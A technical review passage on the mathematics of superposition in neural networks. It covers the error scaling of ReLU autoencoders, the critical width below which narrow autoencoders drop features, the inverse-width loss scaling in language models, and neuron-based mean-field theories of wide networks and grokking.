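With 10,000 features, p = 0.005 and a width of 1,000, about 50 features are active and the smallest possible σ is 0.122. Minimizing L numerically gives a ≈ 1.49 and b ≈ −0.45. The readout is zero unless x + ν exceeds 0.30, which is about 2.5 standard deviations of the interference. Without interference, the readout is 1.04 for a feature with value 1 but only 0.29 for one with value 0.5, because the large a compensates for the bias only at high values.

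The squared error, summed over all features, is 2.66 per input, compared with 16.6 for a network that always outputs each feature's average. The 9,950 inactive features contribute only 0.40 of the 2.66.

The same trade-off determines how the loss scales when features are very sparse. Let the threshold be s standard deviations of the interference. As in sparse recovery, s has to grow like √(2 ln(1/p)) to keep the error of the many inactive features small. The threshold lowers every active feature by sσ. Raising a restores the values on average, but for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a squared error of s²σ²/4 remains. Multiplying this by the E active features, with σ² ≈ E/(3m), gives a total error of about

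(E²/6m) ln(n/E).

Cowsik and colleagues derived the scaling without the factor of 1/6. Guo and colleagues later derived the factor for general feature values, and their experiments confirmed the scaling for layers wide enough to represent every feature. In the example, the formula gives 2.2, below the numerical value of 2.66.

At a very small width m, the total error is about E/3, as if the network represented nothing. The error starts to fall quickly once m is several times larger than the active count E, which can happen while m is still far below the number of features n. Doubling the width then halves the error, and doubling the active count roughly quadruples it. Adding features without changing the active count raises the error only logarithmically. An accurate readout therefore needs many more neurons than active features, but it can have fewer neurons than total features.

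### Evidence from trained networks

Cowsik and colleagues trained networks with between 128 and 8,192 features over a wide range of p and m/n. In the smallest networks, the diagonal entries varied considerably, especially when p and m/n were both small, but the variation shrank as n grew. The same was true of the biases. At 8,192 features, the variance of the interference was nearly identical in all rows.

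To test whether the interference is Gaussian, they computed

Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Gᵢⱼ|³ / (Σⱼ≠ᵢ Gᵢⱼ²)^(3/2)

for each row and took the largest value. This ratio is 1 if a single entry dominates the row and about 1/√n if all entries have the same size. It tended towards zero as n grew. However, the test covers only the weights. Including the sparse feature values changes 1/√n to about 1.3/√E, so the Gaussian approximation also needs a large active count.

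The theory predicts that the detailed pattern of the entries doesn't matter. Cowsik and colleagues checked this with hand-built weights. They took a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another, and kept m of its n rows. The columns of this smaller table, divided by √m, are the feature directions.

The smallest interesting case has four features and two neurons. One choice of rows is (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The columns are then (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), which form two opposite pairs at right angles. Small trained networks sometimes learn this arrangement. In every larger case, G also has equal diagonal entries and reaches the lower limit on σ². With 256 features and 40 neurons, the entries of G form the intricate repeating pattern that gave *The Persian Rug* its name.

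Cowsik and colleagues optimized a and b numerically, and the hand-built networks then had essentially the same loss as trained ones across the range of widths. The losses match even though the entries of a trained G look random and those of the hand-built G are highly regular, which is good evidence that only the three order parameters matter. The matching losses also indicate that training comes close to the best symmetric solution. A better solution without the symmetry could still exist, and Guo and colleagues later found that sufficiently narrow networks leave some features out, even though all features are equally frequent and important.

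### Other functions in place of the ReLU

A pointwise decoder applies the same function to each reading separately. According to Cowsik and colleagues, replacing the ReLU with any other pointwise function, or adding a rule that filters out some readings, improves the loss by at most a constant factor. This limit would apply to many proposed variants of sparse autoencoders, including those that keep only the largest readings.

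The proof uses a decoder that is given the set of active features. For u, it still receives only the sum u + ν, so its best estimate is the average value of u given that sum. The remaining error is at least a constant times σ² when σ is small. The total error is therefore at least of order E²/m, whichever function the decoder uses.

The ReLU's error is of order (E²/m) ln(n/E), so the two results differ by a logarithm and do not quite establish a constant factor. The logarithm comes from the amount the bias subtracts from active features. If the interference is extremely weak, a function that sets small readings to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged avoids this loss. Its advantage over the ReLU then grows without limit as features become sparser, although very slowly.

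At realistic sizes, the ReLU is hard to improve on. The table gives the total squared error for the example with 10,000 features, 50 active on average, and a width of 1,000. The last three rows follow from the Gaussian model with the smallest possible σ².

| Decoder | Squared error per input |
|---|---|
| Always outputs the average | 16.6 |
| Best linear decoder | 14.9 |
| ReLU with the best a and b | 2.7 |
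| Best pointwise function | 2.1 |
| Best function if the active features are known | 0.6 |

The best possible function reduces the error of the ReLU by only about 20 percent. Cowsik and colleagues also conclude that the error comes mainly from the values of the features, not from deciding which features are active. The last two rows show the opposite for this example, since knowing the active features would remove almost three quarters of the remaining error. A feature with value 0.2 is hard to distinguish from an inactive one when the interference has a standard deviation of 0.12. The conclusion of Cowsik and colleagues holds only for much weaker interference.

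Decoders that combine the readings can do far better. With random directions, an ℓ1 decoder would recover the features exactly at this width, so the layer contains information that no pointwise decoder can extract. Cowsik and colleagues infer that sparse autoencoders need a different architecture to recover feature values precisely.

### An assumed symmetry

This is a mean-field theory in the sense that one Gaussian variable replaces all the other features. But it has no self-consistency equation like the one for Weiss's magnet, and no reaction term, because the readout takes a single pass. The order parameters come from minimizing the loss.

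After observing the symmetry in trained networks, Cowsik and colleagues also assumed it in the calculation rather than deriving it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the analysis as heuristic.

A replica calculation would give each possible weight matrix a probability that decreases with its loss, and treat the training data as the quenched disorder. In principle, it could predict whether the symmetric solution is typical, whether it is stable, and how much training data is needed to find it.

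Replica calculations over trained weights exist for other tasks. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) applies the method to a network that learns to imitate a target network, and its order parameters compare the two networks' weights. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) treats masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of their input. Its order parameters include the overlap between the learned weights and a hidden direction in the data. Nobody seems to have published such a calculation for the superposition autoencoder.

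### Proofs for related autoencoders

Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied the same formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), but with feature values of exactly 0 or 1 and directions given in advance. They asked when the output is nonzero for exactly the active features. For nearly tight frames in which no two directions overlap strongly, they proved that this recovery succeeds with high probability as long as the average number of active features is at most of order m/ln n. If recovery must succeed for every possible set of active features, the limit drops to order √m, even for tight frames whose overlaps all have the same size. With 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, these expressions are about 109 and 32, ignoring constant factors. The high-probability result confirms that the load can be high, but it does not establish whether training finds suitable directions.

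In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds on the lowest loss that any weights can reach. Their network has no bias and uses an odd power tᵏ in place of the ReLU, and its feature values are symmetric around zero. They measured how far the loss falls below that of a network that outputs zero. Without superposition, the reduction is of order pm, as if the network reproduced m features. With superposition, it is of order pmᵏ when p is below m⁻ᵏ and there are more than mᵏ features.

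The power helps because it suppresses small numbers more than large ones. Raising an overlap of 1/√m to the power k and squaring the result gives m⁻ᵏ, so the squared interference from mᵏ features adds up to about 1. For k = 3 and a width of 10, the network can use about 1,000 features instead of 10, apart from constants. But at these firing probabilities, at most one of the 1,000 features is active on average. Cowsik and colleagues study the opposite regime, where they average over many active features. For less sparse inputs, the upper and lower bounds of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner no longer match. Their proof also relies on a set of directions constructed with number theory, and they doubt that gradient descent finds anything so structured.

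Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, proved what training converges to for a different network in the proportional limit. The network's compressed layer keeps only the signs of the m neuron values, its decoder is linear, and the active features have Gaussian values. A version of gradient descent converges to a compression matrix with orthogonal rows of length one and a readout proportional to its transpose. This is the same tight-frame structure that minimizes interference in the theory of Cowsik and colleagues.

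If each feature has variance 1, the final loss per feature is 1 − (2/π)(m/n), however sparse the features are. At a load of 10 the loss is 0.94, so the network captures only 6 percent of the variance. The proof replaces the random pattern of active features with its average and shows that the resulting error vanishes as the network grows. This justifies using a mean-field approximation during training, which physicists usually have to assume is valid.

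Sparsity brings no benefit because the decoder is linear. Kögler and colleagues proved that applying a suitable function to each output lowers the loss, and that a decoder with several layers can lower it further. They calculated these losses by matching the decoder's layers to the steps of a message-passing algorithm, for which state evolution gives the error.

The distribution of feature values also matters. If active features all have the same size and are equally likely to be positive or negative, a random rotation is better than giving each neuron a single feature when fewer than about 64 percent of the features are active, and worse above that. In experiments, gradient descent found one solution or the other, depending on the sparsity.

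## When a narrow autoencoder leaves features out

A trained autoencoder treats interchangeable features alike only if its layer is wide enough. Guo and colleagues trained autoencoders on 10,000 features with equal firing probabilities and equal importance, and found that narrow networks represent some of these features and ignore the rest. Cowsik and colleagues had assumed that the same kind of autoencoder treats such features alike.

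### Identical features, two groups

On average, 50 features are active on each input, with values spread evenly between 0 and 2. This range makes squared errors four times as large as they would be for values between 0 and 1. The feature directions start as random unit vectors, and the biases start at zero. Each of the 30,000 training steps uses new inputs, so the results don't depend on the size of a dataset.

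In wide networks, all feature directions end up with nearly the same length, and all biases are nearly equal. In narrow networks, the lengths form two clusters, one near zero and one of order 1, and the biases also form two clusters. The network drops the features with lengths near zero, so they are missing on every input. Since nothing in the data distinguishes the features, the random starting directions presumably determine which ones the network keeps.

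To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use

r = (Σᵢ |wᵢ|²)² / Σᵢ |wᵢ|⁴.

If k directions have the same length and the others are zero, r equals k. The order parameter is the fraction r/n, which rises continuously with the width until it reaches 1. The magnetization in Weiss's model of a magnet also changes continuously, whereas recall in a Hopfield network disappears abruptly.

Even the narrow networks are in superposition, because r is larger than m at every width. A network with one feature per neuron can always improve by adding a feature in the opposite direction to an existing one, as in the example of two features that share a neuron.

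The network drops some features entirely because doing so removes their interference with the others. Shortening all directions a little instead would weaken the signal and the interference equally, so it would not make any feature easier to read.

### The cost of keeping a feature

The theory assumes two groups: r features have directions of equal length and equal biases, and the other n − r have no direction at all. The total squared error per input is then

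L(r) = rK + (n − r)D,

where K is the error of a represented feature and D is the error of a dropped one.

The best output for a dropped feature is its average value, so D is the feature's variance, 4p/3 − p². With p = 0.005, this is 0.0066, and a network that drops all 10,000 features has a total error of about 66.

The error K comes from interference. Guo and colleagues treat the interference as Gaussian, with the smallest variance that the Welch bound allows for r directions:

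(4/3) · rp · (r − m) / (m(r − 1)).

This is the earlier estimate of interference, with r features in place of n. For each r, they choose the length and bias that minimize K. They then choose the r that minimizes L. If that r equals n, the network represents all n features.

When features are sparse and the interference is weak, K has a simple form. With the same threshold as before, about √(2 ln(1/p)) standard deviations of the interference, it is

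K ≈ (2/3)(p²r/m) ln(1/p).

A tempting way to find the critical width is to set K equal to D with r = n. This gives m = ½E ln(n/E), or 132 neurons for the example. However, it ignores the effect on the other features. Because K is itself proportional to r, the total cost of representation, rK, grows as r², and the last feature adds 2K rather than K. Half of that is its own error and half is the extra interference it causes elsewhere. The critical width is therefore twice as large:

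m* = E ln(n/E) ≈ 265.

For other distributions of active values, with mean v and variance σ², the formula has a prefactor of 4σ²/(v² + σ²), which is 1 for values between 0 and 2. This prefactor is unreliable. It makes the predicted critical width increase with the spread of the values, from zero when all active values are equal, but in the trained networks the critical width decreases as the spread increases.

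The likely reason is that the simple form of K assumes a threshold much smaller than the active values. This approximation fails at the estimated critical width, where the formula uses it. There, the threshold of √(2 ln(n/E)) standard deviations of the interference equals 1.63 for any n and E, while the average active value is 1.

We can avoid this problem by minimizing the Gaussian loss numerically, without assuming weak interference. If we fix the number of active features at its average, the transition is at a width of about 340. Guo and colleagues do not measure the exact transition for this example, but they treat trained networks of width 350 or more as fully representing the features. The simple formula is too low by roughly a quarter, and the full Gaussian theory fits well.

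At a width of 340 the load is 29, so the autoencoder can represent every feature even in heavy superposition. The critical width depends only weakly on the number of features. With a million features and still 50 active, the simple formula gives a critical width of 495 neurons.

### The same logarithm in a decoding problem

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a single threshold can identify exactly the active features, with directions fixed in advance. Their proof requires a similar width, of order E ln n. Both calculations compare a threshold with interference whose variance is proportional to E/m. The threshold must be about √(2 ln n) standard deviations to avoid false positives altogether, but √(2 ln(n/E)) is enough to make them rarer than active features.

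The constants are very different. For a tight frame of unit vectors whose largest overlap is μ, their theorem guarantees success with probability 1 − ε if

E ≤ m [1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6].

With 10,000 features, 50 active and a 10 percent chance of failure, this requires about 4,900 neurons even without the μ term. That is more than ten times the width at which the autoencoder starts to represent every feature. The theorem gives a sufficient width, which may be far from the smallest one, and it requires all 10,000 readouts to be right at once, whereas the autoencoder only has to do better than it would by dropping features. The autoencoder can also represent every feature without recovering them accurately. At the transition, its squared error is still about half that of a network that represents nothing.

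### The loss on both sides

The table shows what the Gaussian theory gives for three widths, again with the number of active features fixed at its average.

| Width | Features represented | Standard deviation of interference | Squared error per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,900 | 0.43 | 57 |
| 340 | 10,000 | 0.43 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.24 | 11 |

Below the transition, each added neuron lets the network represent about 29 more features, and the interference stays the same. Above the transition, the network already represents every feature, so extra width reduces the interference instead.

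Far below the critical width, the loss is close to 4E/3, which is proportional to the active count and hardly depends on the width m. Far above it, the loss follows the inverse-width law of Cowsik and colleagues, which becomes (2/3)(E²/m) ln(n/E) for values between 0 and 2. The loss of the trained networks follows each law in its own range, and the curve bends near the transition. Guo and colleagues also varied the active count, and the transitions lined up when they divided each width by E ln(n/E).

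The number of features per neuron varies across the trained narrow networks and peaks near the transition. This is probably because too few represented features are active at once in a narrow network for the average to be reliable. At a width of 100, about 15 would be active, varying by about 4 from input to input. Inputs with many active features cause disproportionately large errors, which increases the error added by representing each feature.

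For wider networks, the theory slightly overestimates the loss. To find out why, Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all directions must have the same length. Above the transition, this variant behaves almost exactly like the original. The variance of its overlaps is at the Welch limit, as the theory assumes, but the interference is not quite Gaussian, because large positive values are rarer than a Gaussian predicts. Only positive interference can pass through the ReLU and produce false positives, so training has produced an arrangement of directions that makes the harmless negative side of the distribution heavier.

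The loss calculated from the measured overlaps, instead of from a Gaussian, matched the trained loss. The error therefore comes from the Gaussian shape, not from treating the interference as independent of the feature's own value. The asymmetry depends mainly on m/n and vanishes as this ratio goes to zero. In this respect the theory becomes more accurate with heavier packing, provided that enough features are active.

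The transition is strictly sharp only in the limit of many features with few active, not at these sizes. The experiments also showed little of the growth in fluctuations that physicists expect near a continuous transition. Across ten random seeds, the fraction of represented features varied only slightly more just below the transition than elsewhere, and the relative variation of the loss had no peak.

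### When some features fire more often

Some features in real data occur more often than others. Guo and colleagues gave feature i a firing probability proportional to i^(−ε) and kept the average number of active features the same. At ε = 0.2, the most frequent of 10,000 features fires about five times as often as the average.

Narrow networks then keep the frequent features and drop the rare ones. The critical width rises with ε because the rarest features are the last to be worth representing. Dropping a rare feature increases the loss only slightly, but interference of a given strength causes false positives as often on a rare feature as on a frequent one. The two-group theory accounts for this rise in critical width once it adds features in order of frequency.

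The theory does not capture how the loss changes with ε. For wide networks, it predicts the same interference for every feature, so the loss should depend only on the average firing probability and stay the same for every ε. In the experiments, the loss falls as ε increases. The theory leaves out that a network can place its feature directions unevenly and give frequent features more room.

The leverage score measures this room. If ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length one, the score is

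hᵢ = ŵᵢᵀ (Σⱼ ŵⱼŵⱼᵀ)⁻¹ ŵᵢ,

where the sum runs over the represented features. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to m if the directions span the layer, so hᵢ is the share of the m dimensions that belongs to feature i. A feature at right angles to all others has a score of 1, and five directions evenly spaced in a plane have a score of 2/5 each. For nearly tight arrangements, the squared overlaps of a feature with all others add up to about 1/hᵢ − 1. When hᵢ is small, doubling a feature's share thus roughly halves the variance of its interference.

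A rough calculation shows why uneven shares help. Suppose the error of feature i is proportional to pᵢ/hᵢ, since interference matters most when the feature is active. If the shares sum to m, the total error is smallest when hᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ, so a feature that fires four times as often gets twice the share. Compared with equal shares, this reduces the total error by about 1 percent at ε = 0.2 and 11 percent at ε = 0.5.

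Guo and colleagues do the calculation more carefully by expanding the loss for small differences in firing probability. The expansion predicts that a more frequent feature has a larger share, a shorter direction and a bias closer to zero. The trained networks show all three effects, and the relation between leverage and overlaps holds for every feature in the network they tested. But the expansion overestimates the effects. It requires firing probabilities close to the average, and they are already too far from it at ε = 0.2. It also assumes a nearly tight frame, although all shares are equal when the frame is exactly tight, and it ignores which features overlap with which.

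When feature frequencies are very unequal, the features no longer fall into two clear groups, represented and dropped. The transition is well defined up to about ε = 1, but at ε = 2 the lengths of the directions vary smoothly from frequent to rare features.

### Inverse width in language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, connected the inverse-width law to language models. Liu, Liu and Gore trained the autoencoder with an extra optimizer term that either shrinks the feature directions or pulls their lengths towards one. When the term shrinks the directions, the network keeps mainly the most frequent features, and the loss comes from the features it drops. The loss is then a power law in the width only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law. When the term pulls the lengths towards one, the network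 represents nearly all features, and the loss falls roughly as 1/m for many different frequency distributions.

Very unequal feature frequencies are an exception. If the i-th most frequent feature has frequency proportional to i^(−α), the fitted exponent of the loss is about the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so it exceeds 1 when α is above 1.5. This rule is empirical and has no derivation.

The two studies disagree about how the loss depends on the active count E. Liu and colleagues found that the loss is proportional to E, whereas Guo and colleagues found that it grows almost as E² in wide networks. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 features, with the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i. This limits E to about 7, and most of their experiments set it to 1. The averaging behind the E² law requires more active features than that.

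To compare the autoencoder with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature whose direction is the corresponding row of the matrix that turns the model's final state into predictions. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04).

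The overlaps are weak evidence, since random directions have the same mean squared overlap. The exponent is more informative, but wider language models are usually deeper too, so a fit to width alone mixes the effects of width and depth. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by fitting separate power laws for width, depth and the amount of training data. They used about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, language models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent 1.2 ± 0.3. This is the best evidence so far that the loss of language models falls inversely with width.

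Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that such exponents are the same for all current language models and that data and architecture affect only the coefficients. Most of their fits fix the exponents in advance, so a good fit shows that those values are possible but does not measure them. They concede that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes for firm conclusions about width. In the Farseer family, depth is exactly proportional to width, so their effects cannot be separated. The exponent varies even among models of superposition. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports about 1.3 for a related model with widths from 32 to 512.

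Even an exponent of 1 would not identify superposition as the cause, because averaging many neurons that do the same job with independent errors also gives an error that falls as 1/m, even when there is enough room for all the features. Other theories derive the scaling of the loss from power laws in the data, and Liu and Gore accept that these theories may hold early in training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support an empirical connection, but that nobody has established its mechanism.

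### A critical width for a language model

Whether a language model is above or below the transition depends on what counts as a feature. Pythia-410M has a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If tokens are the features and one is active at a time, E ln(n/E) is about 11, and the model's width is far above the critical width, although averaging over active features makes little sense when there is only one.

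Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, counted features with sparse autoencoders instead. They found 28,665 features in the middle layer of the same model, with about 218 active at a time. With these counts, the same expression gives 1,065, slightly more than the model's actual width.

We can conclude little from this small difference. In the toy model, the formula was off by about a quarter. The feature count also depends on the size of the sparse autoencoder. It had room for only 32,768 features and used almost 90 percent of them, so a larger one might well have found more. The active count depends on how strongly training penalizes active features, and for one of the other layers the paper gives two incompatible values, about 7,400 and 235.

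Sarkar and Deka used the count to predict the results of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". They assumed that each dimension of the student can hold about 27 features and that the student keeps the most important ones. The features it drops should then set a lower limit on its loss. They trained five students with the same depth as the teacher.

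| Student width | Features dropped, predicted | Final loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.586 |

Narrower students do worse, as predicted. But the student that is as wide as the teacher still has a loss of 0.586, which a lack of width can hardly explain. Sarkar and Deka add a constant for this baseline and rescale the predicted loss, which gives a close fit with two adjustable numbers for five data points. A power law with an exponent of 0.47 plus a constant fits even better. The inverse-width law applies only above the transition, and Sarkar and Deka estimate that none of the students is above it. The exponent therefore does not contradict the law, and the experiment cannot show the transition.

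It also doesn't show that the students drop particular features. Sarkar and Deka tested six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or contains code. A linear readout could still detect all of them in the narrowest student, and its accuracy changed by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Sarkar and Deka suggest that the student loses thousands of finer features, but they did not test for individual ones.

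Guo and colleagues consider the distillation results consistent with their theory and suggest further tests with sparse autoencoders. One such test would compare models that differ only in width. As width increases, the number of features should rise and then level off, and interference should start to fall only once the number has leveled off.

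## Wide networks described by a distribution of neurons

Most mean-field work on neural networks averages over neurons, whereas the theories of autoencoders average over features. It treats a wide layer as a large sample from a probability distribution over possible neurons and calculates which distribution training produces.

### One neuron and all the others

Take a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons:

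f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(vᵢ · x).

Neuron i has input weights vᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, and φ is the activation function. Suppose that training reduces the squared error by gradient descent, with weight decay and a little random noise at every step. After a long time, the probability of finding the network with particular weights is proportional to exp(−C), where

C = βm⟨(y(x) − f(x))²⟩ + ½ Σᵢ (aᵢ² + |vᵢ|²).

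Here y is the target function, the angle brackets mean an average over the training examples, and β is larger when the noise is weaker. Bayesian inference gives the same distribution if the weights have independent Gaussian priors.

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, derive the mean-field equations by following a single neuron. Let f be the output of all the others. A neuron with weights a and v adds aφ(v · x)/m to it, and the part of the cost that depends on this neuron is

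½(a² + |v|²) − 2βa⟨φ(v · x)(y(x) − f(x))⟩ + (β/m)a²⟨φ(v · x)²⟩.

The middle term rewards the neuron for matching y − f, the part of the target that the other neurons leave unexplained. The last term is the neuron's effect on itself. It vanishes as m grows, so no reaction term is needed, as in Weiss's magnet.

Every neuron is therefore an independent draw from the same distribution,

p(a, v) ∝ exp[−½(a² + |v|²) + 2βa⟨φ(v · x)(y(x) − f(x))⟩],

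and the average over this distribution must reproduce the function that went into it:

f(x) = average of aφ(v · x) over p.

The neurons are independent only once f is given. They still cooperate, because each one responds to what the others have left undone.

We can solve a case with one input by hand. Let the target be y = x, let x have variance 1, and use linear neurons, φ(t) = t, with β = 1. If the network computes f(x) = cx, then a and v are jointly Gaussian with correlation k = 2(1 − c), and their product averages k/(1 − k²). Setting this average equal to c gives c = 0.735 and k = 0.53. Guessing a smaller c makes the error larger, so the neurons produce too much output, and guessing a larger c has the opposite effect.

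### The Gaussian-process limit

If we divide the sum over neurons by √m instead of m and keep the noise fixed, the data's effect on each neuron shrinks as 1/√m, so each neuron's distribution approaches the one it had before training. The network still learns, because the small shifts in the m neurons add up to a change of order 1 in the output. In the linear example, 10,000 neurons can produce c = 0.735 with an average product of a and v of 0.007, whereas that average is 0.735 in the mean-field limit.

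In this limit the hidden layer acts as a fixed measure of similarity between inputs,

K(x, x′) = average of φ(v · x)φ(v · x′) over random v,

and learning becomes a form of linear regression based on K. If the target is an eigenfunction of K with eigenvalue λ, the network learns a fraction λ/(λ + τ) of it, where τ is proportional to the noise variance. This fraction grows smoothly, with no sudden change in the neurons.

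The fixed similarity is a serious disadvantage on tasks such as parity, where the answer is the product of a few inputs, each +1 or −1. Göring and colleagues note that the number of examples required by methods with a fixed K grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs and the number of relevant inputs. Infinite width alone does not cause this problem, since the mean-field limit is also infinitely wide.

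### Training neurons against a fixed background

Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan tested the self-consistency condition directly in *Mean field sequence*. They trained a wide network with two inputs and an activation function that is linear in the middle and flat at both ends. Each neuron's two input weights define a point in the plane, and after training these points formed a cloverleaf.

Vaintrob and Greenspan then froze this network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons, each separately from its own random start, on the difference between the target and the background's output. Together the new neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and the network built from them had a similar loss. When the background was a network closer to the Gaussian-process limit, the new neurons did not reproduce it.

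The second result shows that the agreement is not automatic. The experiment supports the claim that neurons are independent once the background is given, although the comparison of the clouds is by eye. It does not test whether the distribution is unique. It also does not test whether the method works in superposition, because there are thousands of neurons for two inputs.

### A transition in modular addition

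Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy after a long period of poor performance. It usually appears during training, but it can also appear as the amount of data or noise changes. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, used neuron-based mean-field theory to predict such a change in a network that adds two numbers modulo a prime.

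Their example uses the prime 401, 1,000 neurons and a squared activation function. The task looks the same after shifting or rescaling the numbers, and this symmetry makes the unexplained part of the target a multiple A of the target itself. The whole background thus reduces to one number. The symmetry also suggests writing a neuron's input weights as a sum of waves with different frequencies. If Φ is the squared amplitude of the waves at one frequency, their cost is proportional to

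Φ − uA²Φ² + (γ/3)Φ³,

where u is inversely proportional to the square of the noise variance. The first term comes from weight decay and the second from the benefit of fitting the target. The third comes from an extra penalty that Rubin and colleagues added to keep the waves finite and the frequencies separate.

With strong noise, the cost is lowest at Φ = 0. As the noise falls, a second minimum at a large amplitude deepens, and its cost equals the cost at Φ = 0 when uA² = 2√(γ/3). For the example's parameters, with A = 1, this happens at a noise variance of about 0.24. In the full numerical solution, the transition starts at about 0.227.

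Some neurons switch to waves while the rest stay random, in proportions that keep the two minima equal. If all the neurons switched at once, A would drop, the benefit of the waves would shrink, and Φ = 0 would again be the lower minimum. Rubin and colleagues compare this process to water droplets forming in vapour, where each droplet lowers the pressure that makes droplets form. As the noise variance falls from 0.227 to 0.175, A falls from about 1 to 0.7. Below 0.175, neurons with waves dominate.

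Vaintrob and Greenspan overstate the evidence in the main study when they describe this explanation of modular addition as "experimentally verified to extremely high precision". Rubin and colleagues solved the theory's equations numerically for this task and found the kind of waves Andrey Gromov had earlier described in networks that do modular addition. The calculation uses every possible pair of numbers, so it has no test set and cannot show a gap between training and test performance.

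Their main experiments with trained networks use a different task, a polynomial with a linear and a cubic part. They trained 200 networks at each size, starting from 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As the networks grew, the distribution of weights came closer to the prediction, and a sharp transition appeared near a noise variance of 0.18. They estimate that a network in the Gaussian-process limit would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

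### Does the method need spare neurons?

A reader of *Mean field sequence* asked whether the method requires a large excess of neurons, enough to fill out the whole distribution. If so, it would fail for networks that rely on superposition. The reader wondered whether a cavity method for features would work better than one for neurons.

Vaintrob replied that far fewer neurons are enough because the network's output on a given input is a single number, even though the distribution may have many dimensions. If a good distribution exists, m neurons drawn from it give the right output to within about log(m)/√m on almost all inputs. Vaintrob expected to prove that the width needed is polynomial in the size of the problem, but conceded that a small width changes the mean field substantially.

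The sampling estimate is a standard result. If each neuron's contribution aφ(v · x) lies between −1 and 1, an average over m independent neurons has a standard deviation of at most 1/√m, whatever the dimension of the distribution. For 10,000 neurons this is 0.01, and log(m)/√m is about 0.09, or nine standard deviations, so larger errors are extremely rare. By the same argument, 15,000 neurons are very likely to be accurate to within 0.1 on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs made of 100 binary values.

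We can apply this estimate to superposition by giving every feature a random direction with components +1/√m or −1/√m. Each neuron then has a random sign for each feature. If ξᵢₐ is the sign of feature i at neuron a, the projection onto feature i's direction is

(1/m) Σₐ ξᵢₐ (ξ₁ₐx₁ + ξ₂ₐx₂ + … + ξₙₐxₙ).

This is an average over neurons, and it equals xᵢ exactly when the layer is infinitely wide. In a finite layer, its sampling error is the interference from the other features. With 10,000 features, 50 of them active, and a width of 1,000, the standard deviation of this error is 0.26, almost the same as the earlier estimate of 0.25 for the best-spaced directions.

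The reply is right that the method does not need more neurons than features in this example, since only active features add to the error. But a theory that keeps only the infinite-width average leaves out interference. A theory of superposition has to include the sampling error in the loss and let the neurons respond to it. Vaintrob's example is a sparse denoising network, in which interference acts as an extra penalty that the features share.

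The estimate also requires the neurons to be independent draws from a distribution that gives the right function on average without relying on rare neurons with huge output weights. In the example we chose the distribution ourselves. For a trained network, someone has to prove that such a distribution exists, which Vaintrob called the difficult part.

### From infinite to polynomial width

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) supplies much of that proof. The paper characterizes which functions of d binary inputs a Bayesian network can learn from a number of examples polynomial in d. In the mean-field limit, an infinitely wide network can learn a function in this sense exactly when some network of polynomial width can compute it with small error. Networks of polynomial width can learn the same functions.

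The proof measures how hard a function is by the chance that a random network computes it. For large m, the probability that the network's error is below a given level shrinks roughly as exp(−ms), where Vaintrob and Hänni call s the reduced entropy. The reduced entropy is finite for every function but can grow exponentially with d. The learnable functions are those whose reduced entropy grows only polynomially.

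A small network implies a low s because it can be cloned inside a wide one. Each neuron of the small network becomes a large group of near-copies in the wide network, with the connections rescaled so that the output stays the same. For a small network of width W, this fixes only about d + W + 1 numbers per neuron, and the remaining weights can stay random. Random networks are therefore close to such a clone often enough to keep s polynomial.

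Conversely, Vaintrob and Hänni shrink an infinitely wide network to polynomial width. Sampling neurons from the distribution is not enough, because training has shaped the distribution and may have spread what the network learned over a huge number of weak directions. They therefore split the directions by their eigenvalue in the layer's similarity function K. The eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 1/λ₀ of them can exceed a cutoff λ₀. The small network copies the sampled neurons in these few directions and uses fresh random noise in the rest. Using noise there changes the output by an amount proportional to √λ₀. The small network then agrees closely with the infinite one on every input at once.

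This partly fills the gap in Vaintrob's reply. For any function with low reduced entropy, the learned distribution is well-behaved enough to be replaced by a polynomial number of neurons. Vaintrob and Hänni take the existence of the mean-field limit from earlier work.

For superposition, however, polynomial width is a weak requirement. Widths of n/10 and n³ are both polynomial in n, but only the first forces n features to overlap. The theorem also concerns the function that a network computes, and two networks can compute the same function while representing features differently.

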